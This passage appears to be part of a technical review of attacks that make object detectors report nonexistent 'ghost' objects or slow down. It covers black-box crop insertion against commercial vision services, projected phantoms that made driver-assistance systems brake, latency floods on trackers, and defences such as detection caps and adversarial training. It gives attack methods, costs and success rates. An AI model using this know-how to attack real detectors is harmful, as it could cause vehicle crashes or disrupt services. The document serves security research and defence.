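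The small differences in the table could also mean that the content of the crops hardly matters. The attack's effect may come mostly from the search, in which case patches of random colour would work almost as well as crops of dogs. In other experiments, random changes often added a single detection but did not add large numbers of them. The ablations do not test this possibility, because they always start from objects that some detector has recognised. Running the same grid search with random patches would show how much the collected objects contribute.

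### Is a faded dog a ghost?

When the attacker first pastes a dog onto the wall, the detector correctly reports a dog in the image. The street had no dog in it when it was photographed, so the detection is wrong about the scene, but a person looking at the image would also report a dog.

As the dog fades, this becomes less clear. If a person can still make out its shape, the detector has correctly recognised a faint picture. If people see only a slight stain on the wall, or nothing at all, the detection is a ghost in the same sense as one caused by computed noise. Crops that the detector mislabelled from the start, such as a tree stump labelled as a bear, are ghosts at any level of contrast.

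A program that processes the detections spends as much time on a faint image of a dog as on a dog detected in computed noise. The difference does matter for what the attack reveals about the detector. Operators want a detector to recognise a pedestrian in fog, so training it to ignore faint objects could make it miss real ones, whereas training it to ignore computed noise has no such obvious drawback.

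It also weakens the contrast with transfer attacks. Faded crops may carry over between detectors because they still look like dogs, but that resemblance is also a reason not to call them ghosts. Viewers could settle this for individual images by naming every object they recognise in the altered photograph without seeing the original. Chen and colleagues report no such test, and they count all added detections together, so their success rates may include both faint but recognisable objects and ghosts.

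### How visible the changes are

Studies of other attacks give some idea of what people notice. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered images side by side and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating was below 2 for perturbation budgets up to 8, but above 2.5 for budgets of 16 and 32.

In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers looked at pairs of face photographs and tried to pick out the altered one. They succeeded 88% of the time at a budget of 16 and 61% at 8. At a budget of 4, they did no better than guessing. Changes may be especially hard to hide in faces, because noise stands out on smooth skin.

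How noticeable the changes are depends on their pattern as well as the budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) studied attacks on models that process both images and text. Ten people saw 40 altered images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, these percentages rank the attacks against each other and are not detection rates. In a separate test that included unaltered images, people recognised 42% of one attack's images as altered at the same budget.

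None of these studies used faded objects. A budget of 32 allows changes twice as large as those volunteers usually spotted on faces, and the outline of a dog may catch the eye more easily than noise of the same strength, but the attack picks crops to match the background. Gu and colleagues call a budget of 32 a "stress test" when they discuss *TrackFlood*, whose standard setting is 8. Excluding SSD300, inserting objects at a budget of 8 succeeded on 1% to 8% of images.

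Fading the pasted objects is useful only if a person or program inspects the images that users upload. Otherwise, the attacker could paste in 25 fully visible dogs and get the same detections without making thousands of queries. At a budget of 32, the fading may not be enough to pass an inspection.

### Extra objects and extra time

Chen and colleagues present their method as a latency attack, but they measured only the number of added objects. They assume running time is directly proportional to that number and exclude delays on particular devices from their study. The assumption is hard to reconcile with *Overload*, by the same group, where NMS time depended mainly on the square of the number of candidates entering NMS.

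A successful attack may therefore cause no noticeable delay in the detector. If each added object produced 15 overlapping candidates (again an invented number), 21 objects would add 315 candidates, far fewer than the roughly 4,000 that took about two milliseconds in *Overload*. Any delay in other software, such as an object tracker, would have to be measured separately.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the attack. Gu and colleagues summarise it in their survey but do not retest it, and the independent re-evaluation they discuss covers four other attacks on NMS, all with public code. Later black-box research has pursued different goals. Navaratnarajah and colleagues add one detection at a time and do not build on the collected crops.

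Their results suggest that a detector can be easy to trick into reporting one new object but hard to trick into reporting many. In their experiments without scores, Faster R-CNN was the detector most likely to report a new object. When Chen and colleagues tried to add more than 20 objects, they succeeded on 35% of the images with Faster R-CNN, compared with 81% with YOLOv8. The two studies used different versions of YOLO and different limits on the changes, which may explain part of this contrast.

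## Tests on commercial services and vehicles

In most of these experiments, researchers ran detectors with publicly available code on their own computers. A commercial product adds steps that its maker may not disclose. A cloud service may shrink or compress an image before the detector receives it, and a car may check its camera detections against data from other sensors. A successful attack on a product produces ghost objects despite all of these steps, but when an attack fails, the attacker usually can't tell which step stopped it.

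### Google and Azure

Chen and colleagues also tried their method of inserting and fading collected objects on the vision services of Google and Microsoft Azure. As before, they allowed up to 4,000 queries per image and counted an attack as successful if it added more than 20 objects. The ranges below cover crops from two datasets, COCO and Open Images. The attack had worked on five other detectors, of which DETR was the hardest to fill with ghost objects.

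| Target | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 24 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0% | 0% | 11–12% | 15–18% |
| Azure | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DETR | 1% | 6–7% | 13–15% | 28–29% |

The results for Google show that a ghost flood can work on a commercial detector when the attacker doesn't know its model, its thresholds or the size it shrinks images to. The attack seldom worked, and only at budgets where people would probably notice the changes. With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 15% is about 9% to 23%, so the difference between 15% and 18% could be due to chance. The attacker used Google's outputs during the search, so the test doesn't show whether an image prepared on another detector would work on Google's.

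It also does not show that the service slowed down, because Chen and colleagues did not report response times. The search sends Google up to 4,000 images, and processing them probably takes far more computing time than handling 20 extra boxes in the finished image.

Chen and colleagues attribute Azure's zeros to the service discarding objects smaller than 5% of the image, which they say makes the attack fail by definition. If the 5% refers to area, each ghost in a 640 by 640 pixel image must cover at least 20,480 pixels, or a square of about 143 by 143. Twenty-one such ghosts would cover 105% of the image, so they could fit only by overlapping. NMS allows some overlap, so success is very unlikely rather than impossible.

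The result is weak evidence about whether Azure can report a ghost, because an attack would have scored zero under this definition whether it added five large ghosts or none.

### What the services do to an image

Google's service had less obvious rules. Chen and colleagues noticed that certain classes, such as "2D barcode", could suppress even distant objects in the image. Ordinary NMS removes only boxes that overlap, so something else must have caused this. They suggest that the service processes some kinds of image differently.

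Such a rule would mislead the grid search, which judges each cell by whether it contains a detection. Suppose 30 cells contain working crops, and the attacker then inserts a crop that the service takes for a barcode. If the other detections disappear, the search treats all 30 crops as failures and replaces them, although only the new crop caused the problem.

The attacker also doesn't know what size a service shrinks images to. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a service that reduces every image to 64 by 64 pixels. A ghost 60 pixels wide in a 640 by 640 image would then be only six pixels wide. With an open model, a researcher could look up the input size and test whether the shrinking explains a failed attack.

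Google limits requests to 20 megabytes and responses to 10. Chen and colleagues stayed within these limits, but frequent requests still appeared to slow data transfer. The service also rejected some images, so the search got no information about the ghosts in them.

They conclude that real services are more complex than they assumed, and that a better attack would take more time and money than theirs did. Either company may have changed its model or rules since the 2024 study, so the success rates apply only to the versions tested.

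### What an attack costs

Chen and colleagues put the average cost of an attack at less than $1. They also give Google's price as $1.50 per 1,000 requests, so an attack that uses all 4,000 queries costs

4,000 × $1.50 / 1,000 = $6

The average cost could stay below $1 only if attacks used fewer than 667 queries on average. This is hard to reconcile with the success rate on Google, where 85 of 100 attacks failed at a budget of 32 with crops from COCO. If each failure used all of its queries, the failures alone cost $510. That is $5.10 per attempt, or $34 for each of the 15 successes, before adding the cost of the successful searches.

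The figure of less than $1 may refer to a detector that the attacker runs privately, or it may spread the cost of collecting the crops over many attacks. Chen and colleagues estimate that renting a data-centre GPU to process 500 photographs costs no more than $3. They call this the most economical option, but at the price they give for Google, sending it the same photographs would cost only $0.75. Google would take about two hours instead of less than one, and an attacker who tested many crops of each photograph would pay for every extra request.

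Time could be a bigger obstacle to an attacker than money. Chen and colleagues allow up to ten seconds per request to Google, so 4,000 requests made one after another could take 11 hours. A serious attacker could easily afford $34 per success, so the low success rate and the visible changes are probably better protection than the price.

### Compression

A service may also compress images, which can erase small changes. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, using query attacks that aimed to make an image classifier label cats as dogs. They ran the classifier themselves and did not attack a hosted service or create ghost objects. They mention api4ai and Clarifai as examples of commercial services that return confidence scores.

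Panebianco and colleagues limited the changes to the equivalent of about 25 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, saved the altered images as JPEGs, and measured how much confidence in "dog" remained. Confidence fell by less than 0.05 for about 15% of the images from Square Attack. The figure was 2% or less for two versions of SimBA, an attack that makes many small, separate changes, and 19% for the researchers' own method, ECLIPSE, which blurs its estimated gradients to produce smoother changes.

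The reported "adversarial success in 89% of cases" for ECLIPSE after compression counts every image for which confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.3. The attack stops once that confidence exceeds 0.5, so it could fall by 0.29, to about 0.22, and the image would still count as a success.

Panebianco and colleagues think coarser patterns survive compression better. If so, a faded image of a dog, with its large shapes, should survive better than fine noise, although nobody appears to have tested this with ghost objects. Coarse patterns can also be easy to see. In a survey of 127 people, more than half of the ratings for Square Attack images made with half the budget of the compression test were "very much visible". Square Attack is the same kind of search that easily added a single detection to YOLO's output.

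### Phantoms on the road

Researchers had already made commercial driver-assistance systems react to objects that weren't there, without computing any perturbation or knowing anything about the models inside. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed flat pictures of objects to a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a system that warns the driver.

In one test, Nassi and colleagues added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. Autopilot also braked for a picture of a pedestrian that they projected onto the road. The Mobileye issued false notifications both for road signs shown on a billboard and for projected ones. A January 2020 preprint of *Phantom of the ADAS* also lists steering into the lane of oncoming traffic as a possible reaction.

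The difference between the two products is consistent with *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of phantom signs hidden in printed advertisements. According to the study, a system with little or no control over the car may only give a false alarm, while one that controls steering and speed may brake or swerve.

These tests start with something the detector should recognise, as pasting a dog into a photograph does, so they avoid the problem of invisible scores. As with the dog, it is debatable whether the result counts as a ghost, because the camera does record a picture of a pedestrian. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which tests fake lane markings projected onto a test track, describes such attacks as exploiting what the model is meant to do rather than a weakness in it.

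*PHANTOM* (2025) reports that images resembling real objects from a particular viewpoint fool several detectors with different architectures. The tests were in CARLA, a driving simulator.

Nassi and colleagues believe the car brakes because Tesla probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car reacts to an object its camera detects even if its radar and ultrasonic sensors do not. This is plausible, but tests from outside cannot rule out other causes, and only someone with access to Tesla's software could check. Newer cars may react differently, since the tests covered two generations of Tesla's hardware and Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Tesla and Mobileye. In the preprint, they wrote that attacks of this kind had not yet occurred outside research.

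Ghost objects can also appear in data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. In a spoofing attack, the attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor so that it records points where there is nothing. If there are enough false points in the right arrangement, the software may detect them as a car. The attack changes the LiDAR's measurements but not the camera image, so it provides little evidence about detectors that work from photographs.

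### Projecting a flood

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SlowPerception*, and Muller, Song and colleagues, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, later tried to make a car's camera system detect large numbers of ghost objects by projecting computed patterns onto the car's surroundings. Muller and colleagues call their attack DetStorm. In both studies, the attacker has full access to the detector, YOLOv5, when computing the patterns, so neither attack is black-box with respect to the detector. The attacker lacks access only to the object tracker in *SlowPerception*, and only to the tracker and NMS in DetStorm.

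SlowPerception aims mainly at the tracker. A tracker stores a record, or track, for each object and compares every new detection with its stored tracks. It typically opens a track after an object has appeared in one or two frames and keeps it for a while after the object disappears, in case something has only blocked the view. Ma and colleagues use this to build up a large collection of tracks:

1. The projector shows a pattern that creates many ghosts of one shape, such as wide and flat, and the tracker opens a track for each.
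2. The projector switches to a pattern that creates tall, narrow ghosts. These don't match the existing tracks, so the tracker opens more.
3. The first pattern returns before its tracks expire, which keeps them in memory.

To control the shapes, the attack minimises

(box width / box height − T)²

where T is the wanted ratio. If T is 3, a ghost of 60 by 20 pixels adds nothing to the sum and a square one adds 4. Two other terms raise confidence and shrink the boxes, much as in *Phantom Sponges*.

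Most of these tracks never appear in the tracker's output because each ghost disappears too soon. In one test, the tracker reported an average of four objects while storing about 2,400 tracks. Ma and colleagues see this as an advantage for the attacker, since a car that reports hundreds of obstacles might stop before it crashes. Xia, Gao and Shi, in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, criticize existing floods as easy to notice because the ghosts disrupt the detection of real objects.

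For the physical test, Ma and colleagues projected the patterns in two car parks, filmed them from the position of a passing car and ran the videos through YOLOv5 and three trackers on laboratory computers. The trackers stored 1,918 tracks on average. The average processing time was 2.5 seconds, ranging from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds depending on the tracker, scene and hardware. The patterns did not measurably slow NMS, the detector's own filter, which took about two milliseconds, the same as on ordinary driving videos.

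DetStorm adapts its patterns to the scene. A camera films the surroundings, and a neural network divides the image into surfaces such as walls, roads and cars. The software then looks up a precomputed pattern for each type of surface, joins the patterns and projects them, updating the result about 29 times a second.

Muller and colleagues carried out 34 attacks in residential and commercial areas, using a research car driven by a human. They measured the delays afterwards by replaying the recordings while the car stood still, so the car never drove with perception slowed by the attack. The table shows the delays in seconds. The normal times come from a separate set of driving videos, so the increases are approximate.

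| Processor | Normal | Average under attack | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 | 7.17 | 8.1 |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 | 3.2 | 6.05 |
| RTX 2080 Ti (fitted in the car) | 0.06 | 1.79 | 3.0 |
| RTX 3070 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| RTX 3080 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

Purdue University says in its announcement, *Purdue researchers uncover vulnerability in autonomous vehicle vision systems*, that the attack slowed decisions by up to 8.1 seconds. That delay occurred on the Jetson Nano, the slowest processor in the table. The longest delay on the car's own processor was three seconds.

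Muller and colleagues estimate that DetStorm also needs at least half of the view to consist of surfaces the attacker can project onto, so open countryside would be a poor location. The brightest parts of the projection were on average 81% brighter than their surroundings, which makes the attack conspicuous. In a separate test with a flat wall, the pattern had no effect on a camera one metre directly in front of it, but from three metres away the detector reported about six times as many objects as usual.

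### Do projected floods transfer?

Both studies tested their patterns on other detectors. The results fill some gaps left by *Overload*, which gave no counts for its failed transfers and did not test whether a flood computed on two models transfers to a third.

Ma and colleagues ran such a test, using driving videos rather than the projector. A pattern computed on YOLOv5 alone made the tracker store about 2,400 tracks with YOLOv5, but only 25 with YOLOv3. When they computed the pattern on YOLOv5 and YOLOv4 together, the count with YOLOv3 was 63. This suggests that a second surrogate may help a few more ghosts transfer, but processing still took only 0.025 seconds. The YOLOv3 count rose to about 2,400 only when they included YOLOv3 itself in the computation.

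Ma and colleagues conclude that the combined attack works in "black-box settings", but their results support this only for the trackers. The same patterns slowed all three trackers. For the detector, every delay of more than a second occurred on a model they had used to compute the pattern.

Muller and colleagues found no transfer of the delay to YOLOv3, YOLOv4 or other sizes of YOLOv5, but they describe what happened instead:

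- 16% of the patterns created ghosts on the other detector, but never more than five.
- 63% had the opposite effect and suppressed objects.
- 21% created ghosts with a confidence below 0.1, too low for the detector to report at normal settings.

The last group supports the idea that some ghosts are too weak to pass the target's threshold, but weakness can't explain the 63% of patterns that hid objects. The 16% would also interest an attacker who wants only one ghost. Five ghosts are far too few to delay a car, but Muller and colleagues point out that even a few could make it stop.

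### From a delay to a crash

All the crashes in these two studies took place in simulators. Ma and colleagues added the average delay for the fastest of their three trackers to the perception of simulated cars. In one scenario, another car moved into the lane ahead of the simulated car, and in the other, the simulated car approached a stop sign. The simulated car crashed or ran the stop sign in 58 of 60 runs, at speeds between 25 and 35 miles per hour.

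The simulation inserted the delay directly, so it shows what could happen if a car's perception ran that late, but not that the projected patterns would cause the same delay in Baidu Apollo, the driving software in the first scenario. The patterns might not have affected Apollo's own detector, just as they did not affect YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 when Ma and colleagues computed them on YOLOv5 alone. Ma and colleagues did not test the whole attack on a real self-driving car, citing cost and safety.

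Muller and colleagues simulated a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, as it approached a junction blocked by a stationary vehicle. With a delay of 0.27 seconds or more, the camera system always failed to respond in time. In clear weather, the LiDAR detected the obstacle at the last moment and the car braked dangerously hard, at about 8 metres per second squared. In rain, the LiDAR missed the obstacle too, and the car hit it every time.

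The three slower processors in the road tests took more than 0.27 seconds on average. The RTX 3070 and 3080 exceeded that limit only at their slowest, so a car with either might have responded in time for most of the attack. The 0.27-second limit applies only to this junction. Gu and colleagues explain that the effect of a delay depends on how much spare time the system has and what it does when a result arrives late. A car that slows down whenever its camera data is out of date could avoid the crash, but an attacker could then use the attack to stop traffic.

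## Independent re-evaluation, running time and defences

Most published running times for ghost floods come from the researchers who designed the attacks. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues (2025) independently tested four of these attacks and concluded that in their current form they are "just fantasy". They chose NMS attacks whose code is public: *Daedalus*, *Phantom Sponges*, *Overload* and Beyond PhantomSponges, a variant of *Phantom Sponges* that changes how the attack shrinks its boxes.

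EVADE, a framework by Monteuuis and colleagues, tests whether an attack still works under realistic conditions. Their evaluation covered 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms, three datasets and three model export formats. It also included INT8 versions of the models, which use 8-bit integers to run faster. They generated 114 sets of attacked images. Gu and colleagues describe the framework in detail in their survey.

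### Changing the model or the photographs

The attacks did not transfer to other YOLO versions, or even to other sizes of the same version. Chen and colleagues had reported the same failure between sizes of YOLOv5, so more than one group has now observed it.

According to the abstract, the attacks fail on other models "from the same family or not", but Gu and colleagues point out that the evaluation covers only one detector family. "Family" in the abstract therefore probably means a YOLO version. The study does not show whether a flood computed on YOLO could work on Faster R-CNN or DETR.

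The fixed patterns of *Phantom Sponges* and its successor also failed on photographs from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed driving scenes. An attacker who prepares a pattern from public driving videos therefore can't count on it working with another car's camera.

Changing the file format did not stop the attacks, and *Overload* also worked on INT8 models. The attacks' failure to transfer between models is therefore less reassuring for an operator who uses a public model without retraining it. An attacker who suspects that a service runs one of 15 public models could compute an attack image for each and send all 15. If one fills the output with ghost objects, the attacker has probably identified the model and can continue with white-box access to a copy.

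### The deadline matters

The conclusion about hardware is less direct than the transfer results because Monteuuis and colleagues did not time every attack on every platform. They timed NMS on synthetic lists of candidates, as Gu and colleagues explain, and compared the results with the delays that applications could tolerate, between 100 and 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a graphics processor (GPU), no YOLO model could supply enough candidates to exceed those limits.

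When NMS ran on a CPU, the delay depended heavily on the model. YOLOv5 can pass about 25,000 candidates to NMS, enough to cause a two-second delay. YOLOv8 can pass only about 8,000, which kept the delay under 500 milliseconds.

A synthetic list of boxes can be as long as a real flood but have different overlaps. That could matter in a plain greedy NMS, where the number of surviving boxes affects the running time.

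Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, used a stricter deadline, counting an attack as successful if the detector could no longer process 30 frames per second, or one every 33 milliseconds. By that standard, *Phantom Sponges* and *Overload* succeeded even on an A100. On a Jetson Orin NX, an attack slowed the detector to 13 frames per second, or about 77 milliseconds per frame. That misses the 33-millisecond deadline but meets one of 100 milliseconds, so the same slowdown could count as a serious failure or as harmless, depending on the deadline.

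The choice of deadline cannot explain the whole disagreement. In *Overload*, the median attacked image took 217.8 milliseconds on an older Jetson with GPU processing, which exceeds even a 100-millisecond limit. Different hardware and NMS code may account for the rest. Gu and colleagues say the original studies left out some of the most important settings, including the confidence threshold and the limit on candidates entering NMS.

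### Limits before and after NMS

One of EVADE's three successful defences was to lower the cap on output detections. With Ultralytics' default cap of 300, the four attacks left between 152 and 300 detections, compared with 6 on ordinary images. With a cap of 10, they left 6 to 8.

The ghosts themselves were therefore real enough, at least on the models for which the attacks were computed. But the lower count does not show that NMS did less work, because the output cap applies only after NMS has finished. Suppose 24,000 candidates enter NMS. Comparing each pair once requires

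24,000 × 23,999 / 2 = 287,988,000 comparisons

The number is the same whether the detector then returns 300 boxes or 10.

Capping the candidates at 1,000 before NMS leaves only 499,500 pairs, about 577 times fewer. Ultralytics' default cap of 30,000 is too high to affect YOLOv5 or YOLOv8, so an operator would have to lower it considerably to protect NMS.

Wang and colleagues warn that this number is hard to choose. A high cap lets ghosts through, while a low one can remove real objects from crowded scenes. In an invented example, 80 people with 15 candidates each would produce 1,200 candidates, more than the cap of 1,000. The code keeps the highest-scoring candidates, so it could drop a faint pedestrian and keep a ghost with a higher score.

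The output cap has the same problem. If an attack adds ten ghosts with scores above 0.6 and the detector returns only the ten highest-scoring objects, it drops a real cyclist with a score of 0.5. Even without an attack, the cap of 10 lowered the average number of detections in EVADE from 6 to 5.

Still, a low output cap limits the kind of success that *Steal Now and Attack Later* measures, because no attack can add more than 20 detections if the detector returns at most ten. This holds whatever the attacker knows about the model, although EVADE tested the cap only against white-box attacks.

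### Detectors without NMS

Removing NMS avoids the extra work that a flood of ghost objects creates for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) that DETR-style detectors may be immune to latency attacks for this reason. But the program that receives the detections may still slow down.

*TrackFlood* tests this with YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, all running without NMS, in front of several object trackers. The attack is white-box and uses the detector's internal scores. A hard count of detections would give the attacker no gradient, so Gu and colleagues replace it with a smooth one. Each candidate with confidence c contributes

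w = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 (c − 0.25)))

At a confidence of 0.10, the shadow on the wall contributes almost nothing. At 0.24 it contributes 0.38, even though the detector still doesn't report it, and at 0.26 it contributes 0.62. These values give the attacker the information that a black-box attacker lacks. A second term spreads the ghosts over the image, because merging them into one track would reduce the tracker's work.

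For each detector and budget, Gu and colleagues computed one fixed pattern from driving videos and applied it to 593 other frames from the same dataset. They measured running time on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detector took 0.99 to 1.01 times as long as usual in every case, because it fills the same number of slots whether or not they contain objects. The table shows how much longer the detector and tracker took together, with the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline in brackets.

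| Detector | Tracker | Budget 8 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47× (0%) | 6.90× (62%) |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11× (0%) | 13.54× (100%) |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18× (0%) | 3.10× (0%) |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37× (0%) | 5.09× (72%) |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09× (0%) | 1.90× (26%) |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11× (0%) | 2.19× (78%) |

At a budget of 8, the attack measurably slowed the system, but these two trackers still met every deadline. A third tracker, BOT-SORT, sometimes missed deadlines at this budget, mainly because it spends much of its time correcting for camera movement. When paired with RT-DETR, BOT-SORT missed 70% of deadlines even at a budget of 4, where the attack barely changed the running time.

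Serious delays appeared at a budget of 32, where YOLOv10 averaged 238 detections per frame. YOLO26 levelled off at about 98, so doubling the budget from 16 to 32 hardly slowed it further.

RT-DETR has relatively low multipliers partly because the detector takes up most of the processing time. However, in another measurement at a budget of 8, its detections rose from 22.8 to 65.4 per frame, more than for either YOLO model, and its tracker took 2.22 times as long. With ByteTrack, four sets of measurements under nominally the same conditions gave whole-system slowdowns of 1.05 to 1.22 times, so small differences in the table mean little.

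The multipliers also hold only if the detector and tracker run one after the other. If the tracker handles one frame while the detector processes the next, a slower tracker does not reduce throughput until it takes longer than the detector.

Gu and colleagues also tried random noise at the same budget. On six frames, YOLOv10 returned an average of 7.5 objects when the frames were unmodified, 7.3 and 7.7 with two kinds of noise, and 10.5 with the computed pattern. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the earlier evidence that random changes rarely produce large numbers of false detections. There is no black-box version of TrackFlood.

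### Do black-box ghosts cause a delay?

In the experiments that inserted previously collected objects, an attack counted as successful if it added more than 20 visible detections. White-box flooding attacks needed thousands of candidate boxes to slow NMS. The figures for an RTX 3090 desktop GPU come from Groundswell, an attack in Gu and colleagues' survey. Groundswell places ghosts where they interfere least with real detections.

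| White-box flood | Candidates entering NMS | Normal time | Time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Overload*, fastest image, Jetson NX | 4,098 | 16.4 ms | 18.7 ms |
| Groundswell, milder setting, RTX 3090 | 13,000 | 15.2 ms | 24.0 ms |
| Groundswell, strongest setting, RTX 3090 | 19,000 | 15.2 ms | 41.4 ms |
| *Overload*, median image, Jetson NX | 24,000 | 16.4 ms | 217.8 ms |

For 21 ghosts to cause even the two-millisecond delay in the first row, each would need about 195 overlapping candidates, roughly seven times as many as YOLOv5s normally passes to NMS for an entire photograph.

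Chen and colleagues did not report how many candidates their black-box ghosts produced, so the true number could be higher than the visible boxes suggest. But YOLOv8, the detector they flooded most often, has only 8,400 candidates in total. If all of them entered NMS, scaling down the median *Overload* delay by the square of the number of candidates gives

(217.8 − 16.4) × (8,400 / 24,000)² ≈ 25 milliseconds

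This figure for the Jetson NX is rough and probably too high, since the same calculation overestimated the delay for images with fewer candidates. It also assumes far more candidates than the attack needed to succeed.

A tracker could be more sensitive, because every visible ghost can create a new track. In *TrackFlood*, RT-DETR's 42.6 extra detections per frame added 3.7 milliseconds to ByteTrack's running time, or about 0.09 milliseconds each. With the two YOLO models, each extra detection added between 0.16 and 0.19 milliseconds. At those rates, 21 ghosts would add two to four milliseconds.

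The delay grows if ghost tracks accumulate over many frames. Gu and colleagues report that SlowTrack, a white-box attack, raised the average number of stored tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. A black-box attacker would need to keep producing ghosts throughout the video. If each frame needed its own 4,000-query search, one second of video at 30 frames per second would take 120,000 queries. A fixed pattern would avoid these repeated searches, but Chen and colleagues built their images one at a time.

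There appears to be no published experiment in which ghosts created without inside access slowed a detector or tracker. Based on these measurements, 20 extra objects in a single photograph would add a few milliseconds at most. The false detections could still do harm, for example by making a car brake.

### Limiting what the tracker receives

Most tests of defences against ghost floods have used white-box attacks. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues filtered the detector's output so that only the K highest-scoring detections reached the tracker. They tested this filter with ByteTrack at a budget of 8.

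| Detector | Limit K | Detections kept on ordinary frames | Total time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | none | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| YOLO26 | none | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

The filter is a poor trade-off for RT-DETR, because the strictest limit removes more than half of the ordinary detections to prevent an 8% slowdown that caused no missed deadlines. The filter might be worth using at a budget of 32, but Gu and colleagues did not report testing it at that budget.

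They also divided the image into regions and allowed at most three detections in each, to stop ghosts from spreading. With RT-DETR, this kept only 33% of ordinary detections. Neither version prevents ghost tracks from building up. With a limit of ten detections per frame and tracks that last 30 frames, the tracker could still accumulate about 300.

The percentages are based on the number of detections, correct or not, so they don't measure the loss of accuracy. An attacker who knows the limit could try to give ghosts higher scores than real objects. If this worked, the filter would still protect the tracker's running time, but it would keep the ghosts and drop the car and the cyclist. The limit applies to detections from any source, so it would also restrict black-box ghosts.

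### Training against ghosts

Developers can also train a detector to reject ghost objects. In adversarial training, they attack the model as it trains and teach it to give the right answer on the altered images. Wang and colleagues adapted this to latency attacks in a method called Underload.

Changes that increased the objectness error in YOLO's training loss affected the model's output in nearly the same way as *Overload*, while changes that increased the classification error had little in common with it. Underload therefore attacks only objectness during training.

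Wang and colleagues also found that ghosts formed more easily on the background than on real objects. They protect the area around each object with a mask, so most of the attack falls on the road, sky or walls. This trains the detector to ignore noise in those places without making it relearn how to detect cars and pedestrians.

The method works as follows:

1. The developer starts with a mask that covers each object completely.
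2. In each training step, the developer computes a small perturbation that increases the objectness error outside the masks.
3. The detector learns to find the correct objects in the altered image.
4. If an attack still produces more candidates than the hardware can process in time, the developer shrinks the masks and trains again.

To find that number, Wang and colleagues estimate the time that NMS takes for C candidates and require

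αC² / S + βC / B < T − T₀

S is how fast the processor calculates overlaps, B is how fast it moves data between GPU and CPU, α and β are constants, T is the deadline and T₀ is the time the neural network needs. The first term dominates on small devices. On fast GPUs, moving data becomes the bottleneck, so a powerful processor does not fully solve the problem. The paper's printed solution for C, probably by mistake, has a minus sign where the quadratic formula gives a plus, which would mean that a longer deadline allows fewer candidates.

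The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the photographs. These are the mean average precision scores for YOLOv5s, on a scale from 0 to 100. VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and BDD contains driving scenes.

| Dataset | Ordinary images, standard model | Ordinary images, Underload | Under *Overload*, standard model | Under *Overload*, Underload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
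| COCO | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| BDD | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

Wang and colleagues highlight the loss of 4.4 points on VOC, the smallest among their nine combinations of model and dataset. The average loss is about 10.5 points. On driving scenes, where a delay is most dangerous, YOLOv5s lost almost a third of its accuracy on ordinary images. General adversarial training, which was not designed for latency attacks, did nearly as well there, scoring 34.0 on ordinary images and 24.5 under *Overload*.

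Underload restored the attacked detector's speed from 13 to 43 frames per second on the Jetson Orin NX. An operator who could accept occasional delays might still prefer the more accurate undefended model.

Underload was tested against *Daedalus*, *Phantom Sponges* and *Overload*, and trained on perturbations with a budget of only 1. It may not reject the faint pictures of real objects that black-box insertions used, mostly at much larger budgets.

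It is also hard to tell whether another training method would do better. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) say in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that it is nearly impossible to compare attacks or defences thoroughly without standardised evaluation.

### Checking whether the objects belong together

A context check, which flags unusual combinations of classes, could catch a flood of randomly chosen objects quite easily. Suppose each pair of classes has a 95% chance of being a familiar combination (an invented figure), and treat the pairs as independent. A flood with 21 different classes contains 210 pairs, so the chance that all of them look familiar is

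0.95²¹⁰ ≈ 0.00002

21 ghost people all belong to one class, and a street with 21 people is normal. An attacker who chooses suitable classes can therefore pass the check with as many ghosts as before. A single ghost person on the wall only has to be plausible alongside the parked car and the cyclist.

Cai and colleagues' zero-query attack sometimes got past such a check without inside access to the detector, but it made the detector mislabel real objects rather than detect ghosts.

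Choosing ghosts that fit the scene may make the attack easier. Wang and colleagues, who had white-box access to the detector, tried to create ghost cars and boats in different photographs. They created more cars than boats on a racing track, and more boats than cars on a beach. On a black image with no background, the two were equally easy to create. A context check would then mostly reject ghosts that are already harder to create.

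### Watching for a search

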